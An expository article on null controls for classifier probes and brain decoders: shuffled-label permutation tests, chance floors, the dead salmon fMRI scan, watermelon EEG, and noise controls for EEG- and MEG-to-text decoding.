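# Null controls for probing and neural decoding: the dead salmon, shuffled labels and an honest chance floor

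## Probes, chance and the shuffled-label control

A null control runs an analysis on material that cannot contain the effect a researcher is looking for. Its score shows how well the analysis does when there is nothing to find. Null controls are important in neuroscience and machine learning, which now share many methods. Neuroscientists train small classifiers on brain recordings to predict what a person was seeing or doing. Machine-learning researchers train the same kind of classifier on a neural network's internal activity to learn which properties of the input that activity carries. Both report an accuracy, and an accuracy of 71% is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure would have scored by chance.

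In machine learning, the small classifier is called a *probe*. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study the layers of a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the general form. A network *f* turns an input *x* into a list of numbers at each layer *l*, called activations and written *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. A probe *g* predicts some property *z* from those numbers. For instance, the network might judge whether a text is positive or negative, while *z* is the part of speech of a word in it. The researcher trains *g* on examples with known values of *z* and leaves *f* unchanged.

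A *decoder* is the same kind of classifier trained on brain recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in many small volumes of brain called voxels. In *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) give the example of a decoder that predicts from the pattern over voxels whether a person made a left or right button press.

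Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. That depends on what the probe could have scored without any real information, and this baseline is easy to get wrong.

### Training data and held-out data

A classifier with many features can fit almost any labelling of its training data. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a toy example with ten labelled pictures of cars and bicycles. With few features, no straight boundary separates the two classes. Adding features eventually makes separation possible, but the resulting classifier may still fail badly on new pictures. A linear model can reproduce any labelling if there are at least as many features as examples and no example is a linear combination of the others. Probes and decoders often meet this condition, since a layer may have hundreds or thousands of activations and a scan many thousands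 of voxels.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained full-sized image networks as usual, but with random labels. On a ten-class picture set, one network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. On a million pictures in 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels and scored 0.11% on the test set. Random labels on one group of pictures hold no information about the labels of another group, so memorising them did not help the networks label new pictures.

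Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe has found something. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, point out that in very high dimensions it can be at or near 1 for the real labels and for every random reassignment of them, so it cannot distinguish between them. The relevant measure is *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct predictions on examples the classifier did not see in training.

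Researchers often have too little data to set a large part aside for testing, especially in brain imaging, so they usually use cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five parts (folds), train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, and average the five accuracies. In fMRI the folds are often whole scanning runs, because images from the same run resemble one another and should not be in both the training and test sets.

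### Three figures that go by the name of chance

*Theoretical chance* is the score expected from guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally frequent classes and one third for three. A *null distribution* is the set of scores an analysis yields over many runs with randomly reassigned labels. Its mean is measured and may differ from theoretical chance. The upper percentile commonly used is the 95th, which only one null run in twenty exceeds.

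*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026), a study of health prediction from wearable sensors and phones, includes a simulation scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination. With 40 simulated participants and no effect in the data, the null distribution had a mean of 0.487 and a 95th percentile of 0.677. An analysis of pure noise would therefore score 0.65 or higher more than one time in twenty, even though 0.65 looks comfortably better than 0.5. The *chance floor*, the score that a real result must beat, has to come from the upper part of the null distribution.

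How far the floor lies above the mean depends on the *spread*, the standard deviation of the null distribution. For *n* independent guesses, each with probability *p* of being right, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* = 0.5, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is 0.071 for 50 test examples, 0.035 for 200 and 0.016 for 1,000. An accuracy of 57% is about one standard deviation above chance with 50 examples and more than four with 1,000.

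Golland and Fischl saw the effect in real scans in *Permutation Tests for Classification* (2003). They trained classifiers to tell 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia from 50 healthy people using cortical thickness. Accuracy settled at about 71%. When they tested on 10 people at a time, classifiers given shuffled labels did as well or better 17% of the time. This fell to 5% with 20 people and 0.7% with 40, although accuracy on the true labels barely changed.

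The formula is only a first guide, because it assumes independent guesses. In cross-validation the classifiers share most of their training data, so Hebart and colleagues warn against the binomial test. It is safer to measure the spread with a null distribution, and the spread can be very wide. In one of the two real data sets that Alve analysed, only seven of the 38 students were positive for depression on a questionnaire. The highest AUROC across 57 random reassignments of the labels was 0.908.

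When classes are unequal, 0.5 can be the wrong chance level for accuracy. Suppose 70 of every 100 test examples belong to class A and 30 to class B. A coin toss gets 50% right. Guessing A seven times in ten gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers A gets 70%, and a classifier that finds nothing useful in the features may well end up doing the same. A probe with 66% accuracy would then beat the coin toss by 16 points but score four points lower than always answering A. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, corrects for this by giving the constant answer (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. The AUROC of a constant is also 0.5. Plain accuracy can still be compared fairly with null scores from shuffled labels, because shuffling keeps the 70 to 30 ratio and the null scores reflect it.

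### The shuffled-label control

The shuffled-label control leaves the data unchanged but randomly reassigns the labels, which breaks the link between them. Golland and Fischl applied it to classifiers of brain images, and Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined it as a general test of whether a classifier has found real class structure.

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the held-out score.
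2. Reassign the labels at random among the examples.
3. Train the classifier again from the beginning on the new labels.
4. Score it on held-out data exactly as before. Steps 2 to 4 make one *draw*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *B* times. The *B* scores form the null distribution.

Step 3 is the most tempting to skip because it takes the most computing time. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that training once on the real labels and shuffling only the test labels shows whether that one classifier differs from chance, while retraining on every draw shows whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. For the same reason, tuning, selection and every other step that uses the labels belong inside the loop.

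*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of probes on language models, uses a version of the shuffled-label control that permutes only the training labels in each fold. This keeps the number of training examples in each class the same but removes the correspondence between labels and activations, so any score the probe still achieves must come from label balance or the fitting procedure.

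The comparison of the real score with the null scores yields a *p*-value, the probability of doing at least this well if there were no effect:

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

For the 38 students, the real AUROC was 0.636, and nine of the 57 null scores were at least that high. This gives *p* = 10/58, or 0.17, which is no evidence of an effect.

The added 1 stands for the real labelling. If the labels mean nothing, the real arrangement is another random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal conditions and the proof, which counts the original order as one of the permutations. Many published recipes, including those of Golland and Fischl and of Rosenblatt and colleagues,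 leave out the 1 and use the share of null scores that equal or exceed the observed score.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how much that omission raises the false positive rate. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected version accepts a result when at most one null score reaches it. When there is no effect, that happens in 2 cases out of 21, so the false positive rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. The problem grows with the number of tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 inactive genes with 1,000 draws each, about 30 will have a *p*-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can raise.

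The formula also sets the smallest *p*-value that a control can reach. It is 1/2 for a single draw, 1/21 (about 0.048) for 20 draws and 1/101 (about 0.0099) for 100. A single shuffled run therefore can never support a claim of significance, however low its score. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small language model at 32 stages of its training, uses 20 draws for each word category, so a category passes at 0.05 only if the real labels beat all 20. A test with few draws is still valid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the protection against false positives holds for any *B*, and that a larger *B* gives finer resolution and a better chance of detecting a real effect.

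### Centring and exchangeability

A null distribution can be checked for *centring*, which means that its mean lies at the score expected when there is no effect. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes on a range of language models to sort activations into three classes, so the expected score is one third. With shuffled labels, the probes average 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the null is centred correctly. Each model's mean lies between 0.326 and 0.341.

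Alve found a problem with the null in a second real data set, wrist-sensor recordings from people with and without depression. An early version of the null had a mean AUROC of 0.471 because Alve had balanced the folds by class using the real labels, then kept them fixed while shuffling the labels. Rebuilding the folds for every draw raised the mean to 0.499 according to the results section, or 0.490 according to the table and the conclusion. The error had made the real result look more significant than it was, and could not be detected from the headline score. Even a well-centred null does not prove that the features are free of proxies for the label.

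The test also assumes that the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that if there were no effect, swapping them among the examples would leave the data exactly as probable as before. The wrist-sensor data contain 788 seven-day windows from 55 people. Each person has one diagnosis, so all of their windows share a label, and those windows also look alike. Shuffling the labels window by window would mark some people as depressed in one week and healthy in the next, which could never happen in this study, and it would make the null distribution too narrow. The labels can instead be swapped between people, so that all of a person's windows still share one label.

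In Alve's simulations with no real effect, a standard test that treated windows from the same participant as independent gave false positives in 70 to 80% of runs at a nominal 5% level. Shuffling the labels of whole participants reduced this to between 2.5 and 10%. The exact rates are imprecise because each setting had only 40 to 60 runs, but the difference between the two methods is clear.

### Emptying the labels, the data or the system

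Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the data and leaves everything else in place. A researcher can instead replace the recordings with noise, or run the full analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights or the dead salmon that neuroscientists once put through a brain scanner.

Each control tests something different. Shuffled labels test whether the score depends on the pairing of labels and examples. Noise tests whether the processing and scoring steps can produce a result by themselves. Random weights test whether the score depends on anything the network learned. *Selectivity*, a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on control labels, belongs with the label controls. Within each type, the choice of what to hold fixed also matters. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles labels only among words of similar frequency, length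 and form, so a probe that had learned only word frequency would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

A result can pass one control and do poorly on another. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested REVE, a large network pretrained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. A probe on REVE detected seizures in 23 young epilepsy patients with an AUROC of 0.793. With random weights, the same network gave 0.691, so about two thirds of the margin over 0.5 remained without pretraining. Shuffled labels could not have exposed this, because the recordings are related to the seizures whichever weights process them. In a separate control on Korean recordings, the random network did better than the pretrained one at distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia (0.667 against 0.570).

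## The dead salmon scan and noise fed to brain decoders

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon through an fMRI scanner and analysed the images as they would a human volunteer's. They reported the result on a conference poster in 2009 and in a short paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, in 2010. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they wanted an object with good contrast and several distinct tissues, such as fat, bone and muscle, and had already tried a hen.

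The salmon lay in the scanner while a projector showed photographs of people in social situations. The researchers asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest, and the scanner took 140 images in 5.8 minutes. (The paper describes 48 photographs in blocks of four, the poster 15 photographs shown one at a time.)

The researchers predicted the signal an active voxel would produce, high during photographs and low during rest, with the delay and blurring of a blood-oxygen response. They fitted this curve to each voxel's recorded signal separately and computed a *t*-statistic, the size of the estimated response divided by its standard error. They counted a voxel as active if *t* was above 3.15 with 131 degrees of freedom (*p* < 0.001) and the voxel belonged to a group of at least three adjacent voxels that all passed this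 threshold.

Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels searched met both conditions, a count that appears only on the poster by Bennett and colleagues. One cluster, with a volume of 81 cubic millimetres, lay in the brain cavity, and a smaller one lay in the spinal column.

### How many false positives to expect

If the statistical model is right, a voxel with no response has one chance in a thousand of reaching *p* < 0.001. The expected number of false positives in the salmon is therefore 8,064 × 0.001, or about eight. If the voxels were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.999<sup>8,064</sup>, or about 0.0003. A full fMRI volume of 130,000 voxels would give about 130 false positives at the same threshold.

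Sixteen is twice the expected number, and independent voxels would produce 16 or more less than 1% of the time. The salmon's voxels were not independent, because the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual. Smoothing blends each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to come in groups. The researchers also did not correct for the similarity between images taken 2.5 seconds apart. This can make *t*-statistics too large, and if it did here, the actual false positive rate per voxel was above 0.001.

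Smoothing also weakens the three-voxel rule. Three independent neighbours would almost never pass the threshold together by chance, but in a smoothed image one burst of noise can push several neighbouring voxels over it. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which pure noise almost always produced a cluster that met a threshold of 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum. They also point out that researchers used the same cutoffs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, and the cutoffs cannot be right for both.

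### Familywise error and false discovery rate

One of two common ways to correct for a large number of tests is to control the *familywise error rate*, the probability of any false positives in the whole set. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate at 0.05 over 8,064 voxels, each voxel would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels carry much the same information. Bennett and colleagues instead used Gaussian random field theory, which estimates the map's smoothness and then the probability that a random map of that smoothness would exceed a given height anywhere.

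The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it as follows. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, choose a permitted share *q*, and find the largest *k* for which

*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ *k q* / *m*.

The *k* voxels with the smallest *p*-values then count as discoveries. In the salmon, a cutoff of 0.001 gave 16 detections where chance alone would give about eight, so the estimated share of false detections was about one half. Even a permitted share of 0.25 would rule out this cutoff.

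The difference between the two rates matters when some effects are real. If 1,000 voxels truly respond and an analysis finds them all, controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05 allows about 50 false detections as well, while controlling the familywise rate at 0.05 allows a 5% chance of even one. In a dead fish the two rates are equal because every detection is false. The false share is 1 if the analysis finds anything and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of finding anything, which is the familywise rate.

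With either correction, no active voxels remained in the salmon, either at the usual threshold of 0.05 or at a very lenient 0.25.

These methods were already part of every major fMRI software package, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues reviewed fMRI studies from five journals. The largest group came from *NeuroImage*, for which they used articles from 2008. The share of studies that corrected for multiple tests ranged from 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* to 75% in *Human Brain Mapping*. Their counts add up to 143 of 490 studies (29%) without correction. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 researchers had corrected. Some researchers corrected certain comparisons but not others, depending on how the results came out. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers were afraid of losing results, since a stricter threshold also removes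 some real effects.

Someone who probes every layer of a network and reports the best one has the same multiple testing problem as someone who tests every voxel in a brain scan, but with fewer tests.

### What the salmon can and cannot test

The salmon is often cited as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame this partly on the paper's only picture, which shows the active voxels before correction. Only the text mentions that none remained afterward. The original data are lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned a new dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before correction and none after. They also published maps in which voxels below the threshold fade gradually instead of disappearing. These maps show weak patches across the whole image, unrelated to the fish's anatomy, and the supposed responses are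 very small. Taylor and colleagues think such maps are useful even with correction, because a noise cluster will sometimes survive it and the surrounding patches would show that it is noise.

The salmon control tests the scanner, preprocessing, statistical model and threshold together, so no one has to guess in advance which step might be at fault. But it was one scan of one fish, a single draw, so it cannot provide a false positive rate. It also leaves out errors that need a living subject, such as those caused by breathing or moving in time with the task. Bennett and colleagues noted that their salmon moved exceptionally little. And because a dead fish has no brain response, the scan cannot show whether the method would detect a real one.

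The researchers tested each voxel against the known timetable of photographs, without using a classifier or shuffled labels. A dead-salmon control for a decoder or a probe therefore extends the original idea. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this by using randomly initialised networks in place of the salmon.

### Decoders trained on watermelons

The closest equivalent for brain decoding is an experiment on watermelons. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted EEG caps to ten watermelons and recorded each one for more than an hour. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in a published experiment in which people looked at pictures from 40 classes. That experiment had shown all 50 pictures of a class in one continuous block, for half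 a second each. They gave each block of watermelon EEG one class label, cut it into 50 segments and divided these at random between training, validation and test sets. A small network identified the class of the test segments with 88.8% accuracy, against a theoretical chance level of 2.5%.

EEG signals drift, even on a watermelon, so segments recorded close together resemble each other. Random division puts close neighbours of almost every test segment into the training set. Xu and colleagues express the shortcut as

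*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*) d*z*,

where *x* is a segment, *y* is its class label and *z* is the stretch of recording it came from. The network learns to recognise the stretch from the segment. The stretch then determines the label, and no response to a picture is needed at any point.

Human recordings gave much the same result. When Xu and colleagues took EEG from people listening to speech and labelled it as if the listeners had been looking at the pictures, the network scored 69.8%.

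The remedy, as with scanning runs in fMRI, is to put each stretch of recording entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Xu and colleagues tried this with watermelon EEG arranged to match two other published experiments. Accuracy fell to chance in both, from 88.7% to 24.7% in a four-class emotion task and from 82.7% to 50.0% in a two-class listening task. The picture task cannot be checked this way because each class has only one block, and holding it out would leave no training data for that class.

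Researchers had disagreed about how much drift affects EEG decoding before the watermelon study. Palazzo and colleagues had argued that drift contributes little and that filtering out slow changes reduces it. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high in every frequency band they used. They do not think that all EEG decoding depends on drift, and they list studies whose designs avoid it.

A shuffled-label control could easily have failed to reveal the problem. If the researchers had shuffled the labels segment by segment, each block would have contained a mixture of classes, and recognising the block would no longer have helped predict the label. The null scores would have been near 2.5%, and the score of 88.8% would have looked like overwhelming evidence of picture decoding.

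In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from a watermelon, cut out 40 one-minute trials and randomly labelled each 0 or 1, so the expected accuracy was 50%. The classifier scored 50.5% when they tuned its settings on the training data alone, and 77.6% when they let the test data influence the tuning. Choosing features on the full data set, including the test trials, raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Subtracting a null score this far from chance would not be a safe way to correct the real score.

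Such faults are common. Khan and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that predict emotion from one popular EEG data set and found at least one of four such errors in 88 of them. In 58 papers, segments of the same trial seemed to be in both the training and test sets. The reviewers mostly had to rely on the papers' own descriptions of their methods, and they say some of their judgements could be wrong.

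### Noise in place of EEG

An easier control is to replace the recording with random numbers. This is especially useful for systems that turn brain signals into text, because they usually contain a pretrained language model that can write plausible sentences without any brain signal.

An early example, *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021), gave text classifiers either EEG from people reading the text or random noise as an extra input. Adding noise mostly gave worse results than using text alone, but not in one sentiment task that used embeddings from the language model BERT. In a task on relations between the things named in a sentence, adding the full range of EEG frequencies was usually worse than adding noise, although some narrower bands were better.

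Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, applied the control to an influential design for translating EEG into sentences. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An encoder turned the EEG for each word into input for a pretrained language model, which had to write out the sentence. Jo and colleagues trained and tested the system with every combination of EEG and noise. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which measures how many of its words also occur in the true sentence. These are the results for the language model BART on one set of reading tasks:

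| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing (%) | BLEU-1 without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

*Teacher forcing* means giving the model the correct previous word at each step, whatever it predicted. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test it gives the model most of the answer. Using it in testing roughly tripled the scores, with or without EEG. When the model had to continue from its own words, its sentences often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For a lukewarm film review, the system trained and tested on EEG produced text about a man's election to the US House of Representatives, and the one trained and tested on noise produced text about a man's degree from the University of Virginia.

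The language model T5 did slightly better with EEG than with noise. Without teacher forcing, it scored 16.6 with EEG throughout and 15.5 with noise throughout. On a second set of tasks, the scores were 16.8 and 16.3. The scores are reported without a spread, so it is hard to know whether gaps of this size mean anything. The journal version, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), again concludes that many such models do as well on noise as on EEG, or better.

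EEG may still contain readable text. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) acknowledges that several well-known systems depended on teacher forcing in their tests. It introduces a new data set, recorded with a 128-channel cap and meant for tests without teacher forcing, and concludes from its experiments that decoding under those conditions is feasible.

### When the length of a recording gives the answer away

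Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MEG recordings of 27 people listening to English stories to find out where decoding scores come from. In one test, a model received the MEG for a sentence and ranked candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word). Its score, Rank@1, is the share of cases in which it ranked the right token first.

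The decoder scored 90.6% on real MEG, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced the MEG with Gaussian noise of the same duration, the score was still 66.3%, so most of the apparent success required no brain signal.

The information came from the length of each recording. Spoken sentences differ in duration, but the model needed inputs of equal size, so the researchers padded the shorter recordings and supplied a mask marking where the real data ended. Replacing the measurements with noise left the padding and mask unchanged. A model could therefore determine how long the sentence had lasted, use this to narrow down which sentence it was, and rank the tokens accordingly.

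Zhang and colleagues then cut the recordings into windows of exactly three seconds. The score on noise fell to 1.53% and the score on real MEG to 5.10%, with random guessing at 0.05%. The noise score is still about 30 times the random baseline, though they describe it as near chance. A preference for common tokens might explain the difference. Real MEG scored about 100 times as high as random guessing but only a little over three times as high as noise. The comparison with noise is the fairer measure of what the brain signal added.

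In a separate test, the model had to match each three-second window of MEG to the audio the person had been hearing, out of 1,464 clips. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes this test from the next-token test, which produced the 66.3%. Here the researchers also split the data by stimulus, so that no passage of audio in the test set appeared in training, even with a different listener. Chance was 1/1,464, or 0.068%. Noise scored 0.079% and real MEG 44.4%. This result is much stronger evidence that the recordings carry information about speech, because noise scored close to chance.

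The scoring metric also needs a chance floor. Many text-decoding studies report BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare the output with the true sentence, and so gives credit for similar meaning. Zhang and colleagues scored a few fixed phrases unrelated to any recording. "The the" scored 0.868, higher than the roughly 0.84 reported for a real MEG decoder, even though it got nearly all the words wrong.

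Noise controls differ in how much they rule out. In the audio-matching test, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on real MEG and used noise only in the test windows. The model might fail on noise just because noise looks unlike its training data. Jo and colleagues avoided this problem by also training on noise, which shows what a system can learn without a signal.

Gaussian noise also doesn't drift as a real recording does, so a decoder given fresh noise for every half-second segment would have scored about 2.5% on the 40 picture classes and would not have revealed the fault that the watermelons exposed. A stricter control keeps the real recordings but shifts them in time relative to the labels. *Brain-to-text* (2015), which decoded spoken phrases from electrodes on the surface of the brain, shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The shifted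 data kept the usual properties of brain activity, and each speech sound remained as common as before. The resulting score measured how well the dictionary and language model could do on their own.

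## Chance accuracy in brain decoding with few trials

With few trials, a decoder can score well on noise, even when the noise holds no clue such as the length of a recording. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 data sets of Gaussian white noise, divided each at random into two classes, and ran three common types of classifier on them with ten-fold cross-validation. They varied the number of samples from 24 to 500. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy on some data sets reached 70% or more. With four classes, where guessing gives 25%, it reached 50%.

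Similarly, the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 24 coin tosses (71%) is 3.2%, so about three in 100 data sets with no information should score at least that high. Larger samples brought the scores closer to 50%. The three classifiers' scores deviated from chance by about the same amount, five folds were no better than ten, and leaving out one sample at a time moved the scores further from chance.

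Combrisson and Jerbi found similar results in real recordings, using MEG from four people and electrodes inside the brains of four epilepsy patients. They used only the moments before each stimulus, when there was nothing yet to decode. They also list 15 earlier decoding studies that did not test their accuracies in a way that accounted for sample size.

### The binomial threshold

Suppose a decoder guesses among *c* equally frequent classes, and its *n* guesses are independent. The probability that at least *z* of them are right is

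*P*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i* = *z* to *n*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) (1/*c*)<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − 1/*c*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* trials are right. Combrisson and Jerbi find the smallest count *k* for which the probability of getting *k* or fewer right is at least 95%. They divide *k* by *n* and use the result as the threshold for significance at 0.05.

For 80 trials and two classes, *k* is 47, so the threshold is 58.75%. A decoder has to exceed it, because guessing gives 47 or more correct answers about 7% of the time. Guessing gives 48 or more just under 5% of the time, so the lowest passing accuracy is 60%. For 200 trials, *k* is 112 and the threshold is 56%. Guessing gives 112 or more correct answers 5.2% of the time and 113 or more 3.8% of the time, so the lowest passing accuracy is 56.5%.

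| Trials (two classes) | Threshold at 0.05 | Fewest correct answers that pass | Lowest passing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 15 | 75.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 26 | 65.0% |
| 80 | 58.75% | 48 | 60.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 269 | 53.8% |

An accuracy of 65% is therefore unremarkable with 20 trials, only just significant with 40 and strong evidence with 200. Stricter significance levels raise the threshold quickly in small samples. At the 0.001 level, a decoder tested on 40 trials has to exceed 75%.

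### Why cross-validated scores are not coin tosses

Cross-validation violates the formula's assumption that guesses are independent, because its classifiers share training data. With ten folds, any two classifiers share eight of their nine training folds, and each trial is used to test one classifier and train the other nine.

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, generated 10,000 data sets of random features and random labels for each setting and counted how many passed the binomial test at 0.05. With leave-one-out cross-validation, between 8 and 10% passed, up to twice the intended rate. Ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation gave 7%. Ten repetitions of two-fold cross-validation gave 1% or less, so the test would miss many real effects in that setting.

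They suggest that dependence between the trials widens the distribution of chance scores, while repeating the cross-validation with new folds narrows it by averaging over many classifiers. The number of features also matters. With leave-one-out cross-validation, 100 trials and a different classifier, the share of random data sets that passed fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000. No single adjustment to the formula could correct all of these cases.

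It can also be unclear what to use as *n* in the binomial test. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes a simulated fMRI experiment with 15 blocks of each condition. With *n* = 15, the test rejected none of 1,000 null data sets, although it should have rejected about 50. Testing every block ten times, each time paired with a different block from the other condition, gives a steadier estimate of accuracy, but counting those repetitions as extra trials greatly overstates the significance.

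A permutation null avoids these problems because it does not assume a particular distribution. Each set of shuffled labels goes through the same cross-validation as the real labels, with the same features, number of repetitions and overlap between training sets, so anything that widens or narrows the real score's distribution under chance does the same to the null. In simulations, Noirhomme and colleagues found that 4 to 5% of random data sets were significant at 0.05 in the permutation test, whichever type of cross-validation they used. The permutation test needs far more computation than the binomial test. It took about 50 million classifications to test 1,000 simulated data sets, while the binomial test took one million to test 10,000.

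Combrisson and Jerbi acknowledge the objection and cite these simulations. In their own white-noise data, the permutation thresholds were only slightly stricter than the binomial ones. The classifiers' stability may explain the difference, since an older proof shows that cross-validated scores follow the binomial distribution if leaving out a fold does not change the classifier's predictions. A classifier with 40 features and 100 trials is unlikely to be that stable.

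The choice of test can affect a diagnosis. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed EEG from 16 people with severe brain damage, who had been asked to count how often they heard a particular word among four. A patient who can follow such an instruction is at least minimally conscious. Each patient had 14 trials, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three patients reached the binomial threshold of seven correct answers, scoring seven, seven and eight. In a permutation test with the same leave-one-out cross-validation, their *p*-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03. Only the last of these was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing 16 patients.

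The binomial test can also miss an effect. In a second data set, Noirhomme and colleagues used fMRI to distinguish 14 people with Parkinson's disease from 15 healthy people while they imagined walking. The best balanced accuracy from the whole brain was 62%, which was below the binomial threshold of 66% but significant in the permutation test.

### One person's threshold and a group's average

Noirhomme and colleagues point out that the binomial test is valid when the test set is independent of the training data. In *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023) trained decoders on EEG from 40 people who looked at pictures and tested the decoders on 51 new people. They used the binomial test to calculate a threshold for each new person from that person's number of trials. A decoder that distinguished faces from scenes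 exceeded the threshold for 47 of the 51, with a mean accuracy of 64%.

Mari and colleagues judged the whole group by comparing its mean accuracy with the mean of the individual thresholds, which is much too strict. One person's score may stray several points from 50% by luck, but luck mostly cancels out in an average over 51 people. The decoder that distinguished faces in pain from neutral faces had a mean accuracy of 54.7%, below the mean threshold of 57.4%, and they concluded that it did not beat chance. The decoder was weak, but it did better than guessing. The standard deviation between people was 5.0 points, so the standard error of the mean was 0.7, and 54.7% is more than six standard errors above 50%. Sixteen people also passed their own thresholds, when chance would produce two or three.

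Another of their results shows why very low scores also need an explanation. The decoder for painful and neutral scenes scored 28.4% on the new people and was below threshold for all 51. Mari and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak signals and passive viewing, but weak signals would bring accuracy towards 50%. A score this far below 50% means that the decoder's answers were related to the labels in reverse, and swapping its answers would have given about 72%. A reversal like this could come from a coding error or from some difference between the two groups.

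### Which labels to shuffle, and whether to retrain

Researchers use "permutation test" to mean at least three procedures. These differ in which labels they shuffle and whether they retrain the decoder, so their null distributions include different sources of chance variation.

| Labels shuffled | Decoder retrained? | Variation in the null | Variation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, with the whole cross-validation rerun | Yes | Fitting to meaningless labels, scoring on few trials, and overlap between folds | New recordings |
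| Training labels only | Yes | Fitting to meaningless labels, and lucky hits on the true test labels | New recordings, other arrangements of the test labels, and part of the link between folds |
| Test labels only | No | Lucky matches between fixed predictions and labels | New recordings, and everything that happens in training |

In *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sleeping brain responds differently to a smell associated with a memory task than to odourless air. They had 23 participants, with about 58 trials each. For every participant, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and reran all five rounds of five-fold cross-validation after each shuffle. Each setting therefore needed 25,000 retrained classifiers per person.

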